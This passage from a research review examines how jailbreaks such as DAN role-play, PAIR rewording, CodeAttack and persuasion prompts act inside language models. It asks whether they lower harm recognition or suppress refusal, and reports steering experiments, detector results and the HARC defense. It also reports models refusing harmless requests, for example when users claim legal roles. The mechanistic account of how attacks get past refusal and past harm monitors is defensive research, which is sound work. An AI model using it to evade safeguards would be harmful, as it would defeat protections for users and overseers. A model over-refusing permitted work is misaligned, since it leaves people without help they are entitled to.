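| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 3% | 19% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 14% | 35% | 49% |

The Llama rows cover only 37 to 50 attacks per model, compared with 240 to 280 for the others, and the 19% for Llama 3 8B is an average over just two vectors. Still, on five of the seven models, the harmfulness component accounts for roughly half to three quarters of the jailbreak vectors' effect beyond noise.

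Ball and colleagues also tried adding jailbreak vectors instead of subtracting them. Vicuna 13B then gave harmful answers in 34% to 83% of cases, depending on the vector, compared with 3% when they added a random vector.

### How far the result reaches

Ball and colleagues call harm suppression a central mechanism on almost all of the models, but not the only one. The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal doesn't correspond to how often an attack succeeds. Attacks that hide the question among writing tasks produced the largest drops, yet one of them, which asks for poems, succeeded on only 33% of prompts with Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, a role-play attack that succeeded on 96% of prompts produced a comparatively small drop. MPT 7B showed much less reduction than the other susceptible models, and removing the harmfulness component barely changed its vectors. Ball and colleagues suggest that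 in such cases a model may recognize the harm and fail to refuse, or its training to follow instructions may take precedence, both of which are forms of override.

The subtraction test has its own weakness. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness adds harmfulness, which makes these models refuse even questions about gardening. So the model might refuse after the edit even if the attack hadn't worked by lowering the harmfulness signal. The opposite experiment, in which adding jailbreak vectors produces compliance, doesn't have this problem, but Ball and colleagues used whole vectors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harmfulness component.

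What the harmfulness vector measures is also somewhat uncertain, since it can induce refusals. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a similar drop under jailbreaks along what it calls the refusal direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses that name for the result of the same harmful-minus-harmless subtraction.

Where Ball and colleagues took the reading may also matter. The two attacks with the largest drops both end with a harmless task, such as a request for a cookie recipe, so the reading at the last token may partly reflect that task. Nonsense strings could also lower the reading without making the request seem benign. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that such strings suppress the model's representation of the instruction itself. Partly losing track of the request is a different failure from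 believing a locksmith's story, even if both lower the same reading. *HARC* (2026) found that a well-known role-play attack left the harmfulness signal intact, so the drop isn't universal.

The evidence on persuasion is indirect, because most of the 26 kinds of jailbreak are templates or changes of style, and none simply argues that helping would be safe or worthwhile. The one closest to false context invents a permission by pretending that the model has entered a special developer mode. Its vector depended on harmfulness more than the average vector did. Without its harmfulness component, the vector lost 94% of its advantage over a random vector on Vicuna 13B, 86% on Vicuna 7B and 69% on Qwen. This favors the view that the model comes to see the request as benign, but the attack also dictates a format for the answer, so the permission may not be what changed the harmfulness signal.

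A defender of the position could add that if a ban on long words can lower the harmfulness signal, a claim about the user's purpose should be able to as well, since the claim bears on the chance of misuse and the ban does not. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs a test in which only the claim changes.

### The user the model believes it is addressing

An attacker who claims a profession or a good purpose tries to lower q by changing the model's picture of the person asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether that picture affects refusals, mainly in Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023.

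Llama 2 refused the blunt requests in a standard collection, so the researchers had another model reword them to be less obvious and set aside 100 for testing. About a tenth of the reworded requests were no longer harmful. Llama 2 answered 39% of the test requests without further intervention. The researchers counted a response as an answer if it started to answer or indicated a willingness to, so rates measured this way aren't comparable with the stricter success rates in most jailbreak studies.

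The researchers changed the user's apparent character in two ways. They either placed about 100 first-person statements before the request, all expressing one trait, such as curiosity or selfishness, or steered the model at layer 13 of 40 without changing the text. To make the steering vector for a trait, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions about the user and subtracted the activations for the answer denying the trait from those for the answer affirming it. As a control, they did the same for a user who prefers coffee to tea.

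| Trait of the user | Stated in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Avoids power | 39% | 41% | 35% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Closed-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Seeks power | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42% | 45% | 40% |

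Of the four good traits that users claimed, only curiosity significantly raised the response rate, to 46%, just four more requests out of 100 than the coffee drinker got answered. Stated bad traits lowered the rate, to 13% for a self-described unlawful user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats users who vouch for themselves as less trustworthy. As evidence, they note that claims of both good and bad traits also tended to increase refusals of the harmless requests. But people don't normally make a hundred declarations of virtue before a question, so the result may not carry over to a single passing remark about one's job.

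Steering had a larger effect, but only when it subtracted a vector for a bad trait. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 53%, and subtracting the "closed-minded" or "unlawful" vector raised it to 48%. Adding the vectors for good traits left it between 38% and 41%, below the 45% from adding a vector for liking coffee. These results don't fit a simple scale of trustworthiness, on which making the user seem more altruistic should work about as well as making the user seem less selfish. The researchers suggest that models may not represent opposite traits as mirror images.

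It's also unclear whether the successful edits worked by changing the model's picture of the user. The "selfish" vector has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to a refusal vector built the same way, so subtracting it is close to subtracting refusal. But subtracting the refusal vector itself raised the response rate only to 42%, well short of 53%, and some of the similarity comes from the method, because vectors built from "yes" answers resemble one another whatever their content. In a separate check, the trait vectors generally did change how likely the model was to say that the user had the trait.

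### Putting hidden states into words

If a better opinion of the user makes the model more willing to help, it may also change how the model understands the request. To look for this change, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method for getting a model to put its activations into words. They ran the model on one prompt and copied the activations at the last token. Then they ran it on a second prompt requesting a description, with placeholder tokens in place of the thing to be described. At an early layer, they replaced the placeholders' activations with the copied ones, and the model continued the text as if it had read whatever the copied activations represent.

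The first test used a neutral source prompt about what some unnamed people are likely to do. The model described people who ask for consent and keep personal information confidential when selfishness was subtracted, and people who try to sell things or ask for personal data when it was added.

They then used the test requests as source prompts and asked about the user's motivation. When they subtracted selfishness, the model described a request for misinformation about a current event as a fictional study meant to provoke critical thought. It described a question about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help the user relax. This is a very literal case of revised recognition, because the requests were unchanged and the model gave them charitable explanations. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how some models write such explanations unprompted while reasoning.

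A few striking descriptions could be lucky picks, so the researchers also measured the tendency with numbers. They had the model complete a sentence about the user's motives and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word, using

(p_good − p_bad) / (p_good + p_bad).

The score is 0.5 if "good" has a probability of 6% and "bad" 2%, and 0 if the two are equally likely. After subtracting the unedited model's score, they found that the score was higher when they removed selfishness than when they added it.

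Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they look. One request asked how to sell products similar to popular brands without infringing trademarks, and the model described a user who wants to respect intellectual property, which the request already says. For the written descriptions, the researchers also edited the activations at layer 13 and copied them from the same layer, so the model had no chance to reprocess the request in between. The descriptions therefore show how the model interprets a request combined with a "not selfish" signal, and are less direct evidence that it had formed a charitable reading in the run where it answered.

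Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) later questioned the method more generally in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested Patchscopes and a related technique on factual questions with two models of about eight billion parameters. With Llama 3.1, Patchscopes gave the right answer 38% of the time on average, while the same model answered 64% correctly when given just the original text. When the researchers trained a model on invented facts about fictitious people, Patchscopes recovered none of them. When only the describing model had been trained on such facts, its descriptions included them anyway. A fluent description can therefore come from the text of the prompt or from the describing model's own knowledge, with little from the activations it is supposed to describe.

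This criticism applies less to the comparison between added and subtracted selfishness. The request and the describing model were the same in both conditions, so the difference in the descriptions must come from the edit. Li and colleagues didn't test descriptions of motives, but their results are still a good reason not to treat any single charitable description as an accurate record of what the model thought.

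### Later tests of the user's influence

*Who's asking?* is now mainly of historical interest because it rests on one outdated model and 100 requests. Its trial on a second model, Gemma 7B, gave mixed results. Adding altruism produced more answers than subtracting it (81% against 64%), but whether selfishness was added or subtracted hardly mattered (59% against 61%), and the preference for coffee made a 20-point difference.

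Its broader claim has held up better. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to read a model's beliefs about its user from its activations. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how targeted internal edits would change its behavior. The closest thing to a replication on refusals is the 2026 experiment by Holmov and colleagues, in which steering a newer Llama model's representation of its user toward benign made it refuse less often. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also connects refusal to a persona, but the persona is the model's own, so the paper doesn't test the user's influence.

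*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure of stated good character. Kucherenko and colleagues gave four small open models harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without a claim to be a defense lawyer or counsel to a supreme court. The claims raised refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while Qwen 3 rarely refused either way. On passages from real Swiss court judgments, the supreme-court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusals from 19% to 40%. This suggests that claiming a respectable role can make a model refuse more often, but because the prompts were harmless, it doesn't show how the same claims would affect a harmful request. The paper doesn't propose a mechanism.

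This position doesn't fully explain how persuasion attacks succeed. Editing the model's representation of the user can change whether it refuses, but an attacker can only write prompts, and in these experiments claims about the user's good character or standing seldom had the desired effect. Either some claims change that representation where plain self-praise does not, or the attacks work in another way.

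Ball and colleagues measured how far perceived harmfulness fell from the level of a plain harmful request, but didn't report how close it came to the level of a harmless one. The requests may therefore have looked less harmful than before and still looked harmful. If attacks made requests look fully benign, their activations should resemble those of benign requests. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found otherwise in models that accept images as well as text. The main axis of variation in the activations separated benign inputs from all harmful ones, including successful jailbreaks. Simple probes could also tell benign, refused and jailbroken inputs apart almost perfectly. Jailbreak inputs may differ from benign ones in ways unrelated to harm, so the separation doesn't prove that these models still recognized the danger.

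## The case that the model still registers the harm

The rival position is that the model recognizes the harm as usual, but the attack interferes with the refusal that should follow. If models learn to recognize harm from a much wider range of text than they learn refusal from, an attacker who tries many prompts should find it easier to prevent refusal than recognition.

This position also fits better with Meincke and colleagues' finding that commitment raised compliance more than any other principle, even though it has no bearing on harm. If persuasion affects the refusal rather than the judgment of harm, the most effective reasons need not be about harm.

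These are only reasons to expect an override. To show that one occurs, researchers have to identify separate representations of harm and refusal inside the model, then find attacks that weaken the refusal representation but leave the harm representation intact.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for representations of harmfulness and refusal in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Apparently the refusal forms, at least in part, while the model processes these tokens, even though they come after the request and add no information about it.

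The researchers therefore read the activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting. Arditi and colleagues had looked for their single refusal direction only among the formatting tokens.

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues also included harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. None of the requests contained a jailbreak. The researchers then checked whether each of these two groups lay closer to the harmful requests that the model refused or to the harmless requests that it accepted.

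| Group | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses. At the end of the prompt, they cluster by whether the model refuses. Both patterns are group tendencies, and individual requests can deviate from them. The researchers also checked neighboring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction put both mismatched groups (harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused) on the correct side in all the models.

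The models accepted some harmful requests that contained no persuasion or false context, even though the models' activations grouped these requests with other harmful ones. Even without an attack, then, recognizing harm evidently doesn't always lead a model to refuse.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible reading of the clusters at the end of the prompt, which is that they might still reflect harmfulness. If so, a harmful request that the model accepts lies among the harmless ones because the model has misjudged it as harmless by that point, and the model accepts it because of that mistake. Clustering can't rule this out, so the researchers also ran steering experiments.

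### From clusters to a "belief"

To compare single prompts, Zhao and colleagues take the nearer cluster as the model's belief. For a prompt with activations h, the score at a given layer is a difference between two cosine similarities:

score = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average accepted harmless request).

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful requests. The researchers interpret the score at the end of the instruction as a belief about harmfulness, and the score at the end of the prompt as a belief about refusal.

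Suppose, in two dimensions, that the refused harmful requests average (3, 1) and the accepted harmless ones (1, 3) at both positions. A prompt that is at (2, 1) at the earlier position has a similarity of 0.99 to the harmful average and 0.71 to the harmless one, so its score is the difference, +0.28. If the prompt has moved to (1, 2) by the end of the formatting tokens, its score there is −0.28. With these two scores, the model would register the request as harmful but be about to answer it.

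Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that used nonsense strings, persuasion or ready-made prompt templates. The refusal scores were negative overall, but the harmfulness scores stayed high for some jailbreak prompts.

The July 2025 abstract claims that certain jailbreaks reduce refusal signals without "reversing" the model's belief that a request is harmful, while the NeurIPS abstract makes the stronger claim that they do so without "suppressing" it. A score that falls from 0.28 to 0.10 has been suppressed quite a lot, but not reversed. The earlier wording is safer and removes much of the conflict with Ball and colleagues. They measured the harm signal at the same token as Zhao and colleagues, but they measured only how far it fell, while Zhao and colleagues asked which side of the dividing line it ended up on. The same attack can greatly reduce the signal and still leave the request on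 the harmful side.

If that is what usually happens, neither position is quite right as stated. Whether the model refuses would then depend on how much harm it must register before refusing.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Steering gives better evidence that harm and refusal are separate, but the experiment needs careful design. Zhao and colleagues found that all three models began to refuse harmless requests when either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction was added. This shared effect means the two directions might be versions of the same thing, although they are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

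The researchers used what they call a reply inversion task to separate a direction that represents harm from one that only produces refusing words. They describe what the user wants, then ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model normally responds to a harmful request with words of refusal, but in this task the correct response is a word of agreement. The harm direction should therefore push the model toward "Certainly", and the refusal direction should push it toward "No".

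| Request | Edit to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | No |
| Make a cake | add harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | subtract harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | add refusal | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, and adding it to the same request followed by the question makes the model answer "Certainly". This suggests that the direction makes the request seem harmful to the model, since a direction that only favored certain words could not easily produce both responses.

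The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer from the cake example, where the answer stays "No", that the direction leaves the model's judgment alone. But the answer would also stay "No" if the direction simply made that word more likely. The bomb example in the researchers' conference slides suggests that it does, because adding refusal there changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". More refusal is unlikely to have made a bomb seem harmless to the model, so the edit probably overrides the answer. If so, the answer in the cake example isn't good evidence of the model's judgment either.

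A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a related objection, asking whether the "refusal rate" plotted for this task was just the rate of answering "No". If so, the reader argued, the refusal direction had not made the model refuse, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. That would cast doubt on the claim that the direction mediates refusal at all.

Zhao confirmed that the refusal rate in this task is how often the model answers "No". The researchers made the model choose between two words because they wanted the directions to lead to opposite results. Zhao described "refusal direction" as mainly a functional name, because steering along it brings out whichever words mean refusal in that context. The effect may be shallower than a true refusal. Without the forced choice, Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes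 answer with something like "No".

The reply's substantial concessions do little to weaken the override position. If refusal is largely a tendency to produce certain words, an attack could plausibly remove it while leaving the judgment of harm in place. The claim that editing refusal never affects judgment is harder to support. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that erasing the refusal direction from a Llama model also lowered its score on moral judgments, while erasing a persona direction did not. This suggests that refusal and moral judgment are not fully separate, at least in that model.

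### Persuasion prompts and the Latent Guard

Most of this evidence concerns plain requests. The result most relevant to persuasion comes from a detector that Zhao and colleagues call the Latent Guard. It needs no separate model, and it flags a prompt if the activations at the end of the instruction are closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. A service could use it to block a reply that the model was about to give.

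The researchers tested the Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken the model and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content. The Latent Guard did about as well or better across the different kinds of attack, and the researchers single out persuasion as a particular strength. On Qwen2, it flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%.

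These prompts had all got Qwen2 to comply, but in 75% of cases its activations for the request were still on the harmful side. This is the best evidence in Zhao and colleagues' work that persuasion can override a judgment of harm without reversing it.

The gap between the two detectors makes the result look stronger than it is. The Latent Guard chooses between two clusters, so random guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard 3 has its own definition of unsafe content and its own cutoff, and a detector that labels most prompts safe can score well below 50% on a set of harmful prompts. Catching 75% of harmful prompts also means little if a detector flags most harmless ones. The Latent Guard seems not to do that, since it was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, but those requests didn't use persuasive language. A better control would put harmless requests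 in the same persuasive language, to check that the language alone doesn't move them toward the harmful cluster.

Llama Guard 3's failure is also a problem for the override position. The model is built solely to judge harm, yet it classified more than four fifths of these prompts as safe. Persuasive wording can evidently make a harmful request look acceptable to a language model, even if this happened less often with Qwen2.

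The Latent Guard missed the other quarter of the prompts. In these cases Qwen2's activations were closer to the harmless cluster and the model complied, which is what revised recognition predicts. But persuasion may not explain all of these misses, because the detector must also miss some harmful requests that come without it. If it missed 10% of those, for example, persuasion would account for only about 15 of the 25 percentage points. Some rewordings may also have made the request itself less harmful. And Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a single harmful cluster may fit some categories badly. The missed prompts are still the natural place to look for attacks that changed the model's judgment of harm, and a monitor of this kind would not protect against them.

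The researchers also retrained the models to accept harmful instructions. The models' behavior reversed, but the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged, so a model can comply with an instruction while still recognizing it as harmful. This result may not apply to persuasion, though, because retraining changes the model's weights, while a persuasive message changes only its input.

Prefill attacks, which write the opening of the model's answer for it, have a similar limitation as evidence. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a monitor reading the harm representation of a small Qwen model caught every harmful prompt under such an attack, with no false alarms. But these models compute the activations at each token only from that token and the ones before it, so text placed after a request can't alter the reading taken at the request. A false story or an argument usually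 comes before the request or is mixed in with it, so it can alter that reading.

In the same experiments, the information about harm that identified the attacks perfectly did not restore refusals selectively. When the researchers added the harm direction back during the attack, the best settings restored 71 to 83% of the refusals, but the model also refused 40 to 50% of harmless requests.

### A refusal that fails late in the network

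If an attack leaves the harm judgment in place, a later step must fail. In June 2026, Zhong and Li showed in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that an edit late in the network is enough to prevent a refusal. The persona in their title is the model's own, whereas the experiments by Ghandeharioun and colleagues involved the user's persona.

Zhong and Li instructed two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to play either a compliant character or an opposing one, and took the difference between the average activations as a "compliant" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20, well past the middle of both models (Llama has 32 layers and Qwen 28), while the models read 313 harmful requests. Strong steering often produces nonsense, so counting refusals alone would have been misleading. They instead sorted the outputs into refusals, real compliance, and answers that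 were incoherent or leaked only fragments.

| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Add compliant persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Add persona, then erase it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Add persona, then erase it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Add persona, then erase it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
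| Add persona, then erase a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Add persona, and add refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |

Refusals fell from 97% to 2%, but over half of the outputs were broken, so useful harmful answers did not rise by the same amount. In Qwen, refusals fell less, from 69% to 32%.

Zhong and Li put most weight on the return to 96.8% when they erased the persona at layer 20. That result shows little, because they had added the persona at the same layer and were only undoing the change. The results from later layers are more informative. Erasing the persona at layer 22 still restored most refusals, while erasing it at layer 24 restored only about half. Erasing a random direction restored none. So much of the persona's effect on refusal took hold between layers 22 and 24.

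The experiment supports the override position mainly because the edit was made at layer 20, so it couldn't affect what earlier layers computed about the prompt. Whatever those layers registered about harm was the same as when the model refused, yet the model stopped refusing. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes the refusal but fails to express it. They also found that adding the refusal direction at later layers partly restored refusals, while adding it at layer 14 did not. They treat the layer 14 result with caution because the addition may have caused a separate failure. Its outputs counted as compliance 96% of the time but leaked almost no harmful information.

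The experiment used steering rather than persuasive prompts. A persuasive prompt enters at the first layer, where it can affect every later step, including the recognition of harm. The experiment therefore shows that a late failure is possible in two fairly small models, but not that persuasion causes one.

Some studies use real prompts, mostly role-play. Role-play resembles false context because the user invents a situation, though usually an openly fictional one. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps the harmful request fixed, varies the parts of the role-play around it, and identifies internal states that, when edited, change whether the model refuses. *SpecCloak* (2026), a study of attacks that ask for harmful code, cites Chowdhury and colleagues as showing that role-play weakens the transfer from recognizing harm to refusing. That finding is close to the evidence needed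 to support the override position, as is another result from *HARC*, in which the role-play attack that spared the harm signal did suppress the refusal signal.

It is less clear whether a role-play prompt acts through the kind of persona that Zhong and Li added. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured what a role-play wrapper adds to a model's activations on a harmful request. In several models with unusual architectures, the added component pointed away from refusal. In one of them, the attack still worked 38% of the time after refusal was strengthened, but only 17.5% of the time when the role-play component was also removed. But nearly all well-known chat models are transformers, and in the transformers tested, the component pointed toward refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhong and Li also steered, the component's cosine similarity to refusal was +0.65, compared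 with −0.18 for their compliant persona. A real role-play prompt and an artificial compliant persona therefore probably affect that model differently.

### What a surviving harm signal can't settle

If a persuasive prompt succeeds while the harm reading stays high, the model's judgment of harm may still have changed, because the reading may cover only part of that judgment. The harmfulness direction contrasts kinds of request, not kinds of user, and Zhao and colleagues checked it with a question about whether a prompt *could* cause harm. A question about opening locks could cause harm whoever asks it. If a model believes that the user is a locksmith, its estimate of the chance of misuse may drop from 10% to 2% while the reading barely moves. The model would then have revised its judgment, but the result would look like an override. To exclude this possibility, researchers would also have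 to measure what the model infers about the user's intentions, much as Holmov and colleagues did.

If both readings hold steady, the model has complied in spite of its judgment. They can't show whether other considerations outweighed the harm or the jailbreak suppressed the refusal, because the harm signal survives in both cases. Even the compliant persona is ambiguous, because it may switch off the expression of refusal or add a very strong tendency to please, which the model weighs against the harm.

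Raising the severity of the request until the model refuses again may not show whether the attack changed the model's judgment of harm or overrode it. A partly suppressed refusal could also return if more serious requests produce stronger refusal signals and the attack reduces those signals by only a fixed amount.

A better experiment would vary the severity of the harm (H) and the quality of the reason together. The researchers would write several versions of the same message, matched for length, tone and format, so that only the reason differs. Under the decision rule, when q is 10%, helping is worthwhile if H is less than 9 times the benefit of an honest answer (B).

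| Text added to the request | B | Outweighing: model helps while H is below | Suppression: model helps while H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason, only neutral text | 1 | 9 | the same limit in every row |
| A modest benefit | 3 | 27 | the same limit in every row |
| A large benefit | 6 | 54 | the same limit in every row |

The numbers are again illustrative, and real models won't follow the rule exactly. Whether the limit moves with the quality of the reason matters more than the exact values. The row with neutral text is essential because *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions can lower refusal of harmful goals across models of different types and sizes. If an attack works no better than neutral text of the same length, its success isn't due to its argument.

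The benefits would have to give no evidence of the user's honesty, since otherwise a better reason might also lower q. This is difficult in practice, so the researchers would need to take both internal readings in every conversation and compare only those in which the readings match. They would also need to test social pressure separately. Flattery offers no benefit to vary, but if it works by outweighing the harm, stronger flattery should still make the model tolerate more harm. However, the same pattern would appear if stronger flattery gradually suppressed refusal.

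In that case, steering may be the only way to tell whether the model weighed the harm against something else or simply failed to refuse. Researchers could look for a direction that tracks the competing consideration, such as the expected benefit or the wish to please, and erase it during a successful attack. If the model had been weighing that consideration against the harm, it should refuse again with the harm reading unchanged. If the refusal had simply failed, erasing the direction should make little difference, and only editing the refusal itself should restore it.

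## The case that it depends on the attack and on when the model is read

A third position is that jailbreaks don't all work the same way. Some attacks lower the model's harm signal and others lower its refusal signal. The answer can also change within one exchange, because a harm signal that is absent when the model reads the prompt may appear while it writes the reply.

The main evidence comes from *HARC*, which Chua and colleagues published in July 2026. They studied what three jailbreaks do inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then designed a training method called Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC).

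### Three attacks on one plane

Like Zhao and colleagues, Chua and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the formatting that follows it. These two readings give each prompt a position on a plane, with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other.

Chua and colleagues placed successful attempts from three attacks on this plane. In DAN, the user asks the model to play a character that has no rules. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewording the request until the target model answers. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. None is a persuasion attack. PAIR is the closest to a false-context attack, because its rewordings tend to resemble educational or safety-minded questions, but Chua and colleagues didn't sort the rewordings by the reasons given in them.

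The table shows the pattern in a late layer of Llama.

| Prompt | Harmfulness, end of instruction | Refusal, end of prompt | Harmfulness while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | negative | high | high |
| CodeAttack | low | low | moderate |
| Harmless request | low | low | low |

DAN looks like an override, and CodeAttack looks like a failure to detect the harm. PAIR is harder to classify because the model answered even though its refusal reading stayed high. This conflicts with Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. Either a refusal needs both the harm and refusal signals, or the refusal reading measures something other than the decision to refuse.

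The regions were less distinct in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high readings on both axes. But in a separate layer-by-layer analysis, PAIR's harm reading was negative in both models, so PAIR's position in Qwen is uncertain.

### While the model writes the answer

To take readings during the answer, Chua and colleagues needed directions computed from answers. They got harmful answers from the models by erasing the refusal direction, then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens. They subtracted the average for harmless answers from this average to get a harmfulness direction. For a refusal direction, they subtracted the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals.

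Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on harmfulness, and CodeAttack answers scored above harmless ones. A PAIR conversation in Llama could therefore count as a changed judgment of harm if the model is read at the end of the prompt, and as an override if it is read one sentence into the answer. Chua and colleagues think the harmfulness signal comes too late to change an answer the model has already begun.

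They describe the model as recognizing the harm while it writes, which may be too strong. The direction separates harmful text from harmless text, and a jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes harmful text, so a successful jailbreak almost guarantees a high reading. The model clearly has information about what it is writing, but it may not have reconsidered the request. False context makes this harder to judge because instructions for opening a lock are the same whether or not the model believes it is talking to a locksmith. A high reading during the answer is therefore weak evidence about q, the model's estimate of the chance of misuse.

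The refusal readings also rose in the answers to DAN and PAIR, which is odd because those answers were harmful and the direction separates refusals from harmful answers. Warnings inside the answers might explain the rise, as might reading each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which favors high values. The two directions for answers are also hardly separate measurements in Qwen, where their cosine similarity was 0.69 at one late layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

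### Training the two signals together

If at least one signal usually survives an attack, training could make that signal enough to trigger a refusal. *HARC* tries to do this with a small set of added weights, about 1% of the model's size. For each harmful training prompt, the model receives a penalty of

max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal),

where each reading is a cosine similarity to the corresponding direction. A DAN-like prompt with a harmfulness of 0.4 and a refusal of −0.1 has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, most of it for the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any reading above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the answer. They also train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

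The penalty pushes up each of the two readings separately and has no term linking them, so any link has to come from the model learning to raise both on the same prompts. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the layers that Chua and colleagues had targeted.

The researchers tested persuasion only at this stage, when they gave the trained models prompts from Zeng and colleagues' 2024 work. The scores below are average harmfulness grades rescaled to a 0-to-1 range, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

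| Training | Persuasion, Llama | Persuasion, Qwen | CodeAttack, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.728 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| Refusal examples only | 0.037 | 0.275 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| Refusal examples, with harmless answers kept stable | 0.130 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| The same, plus penalty on the prompt | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.270 | 3.9% |
| The same, plus penalty on the answer | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.220 | 7.8% |
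| The same, plus both penalties | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.290 | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the drop on persuasion, but it more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless requests. The fairest test of the penalties is to compare the last three rows with the third, which shows that the penalties removed most of the remaining vulnerability to persuasion without making Llama refuse many more harmless requests. General abilities hardly changed. The method also worked on models with about 70 billion parameters, but on one of two tests, the Qwen model of that size refused 14.8% of the prompts it should have answered, up from 2.7%.

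CodeAttack remained the hardest attack. Chua and colleagues argue that this is because the training can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts leave almost none. If so, the large improvement on persuasion suggests that persuasion prompts do leave a harmfulness or refusal signal. We can't tell which from the improvement alone, since the method also worked on PAIR, whose harm reading in Llama was negative. Placing persuasion prompts on the plane would have answered this directly.

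Someone who can retrain the model can also undo the fix with about 160 harmful examples, and Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat it. They also leave open the case in which a model is "genuinely deceived" and registers no harm in either the request or its own answer. A convincing false context might deceive a model in this way.

### Predicting success from one attack to another

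If attacks work in different ways, the internal signs that predict one attack's success should predict another's poorly. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this without assuming any harm or refusal direction. They tried 300 harmful requests, each in its plain form and with each of 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 attempts. They trained probes on five open models to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

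When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right 70% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left one attack out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on four of the models was 41% to 64%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It was 74% to 79% on Ministral, a model without explicit safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

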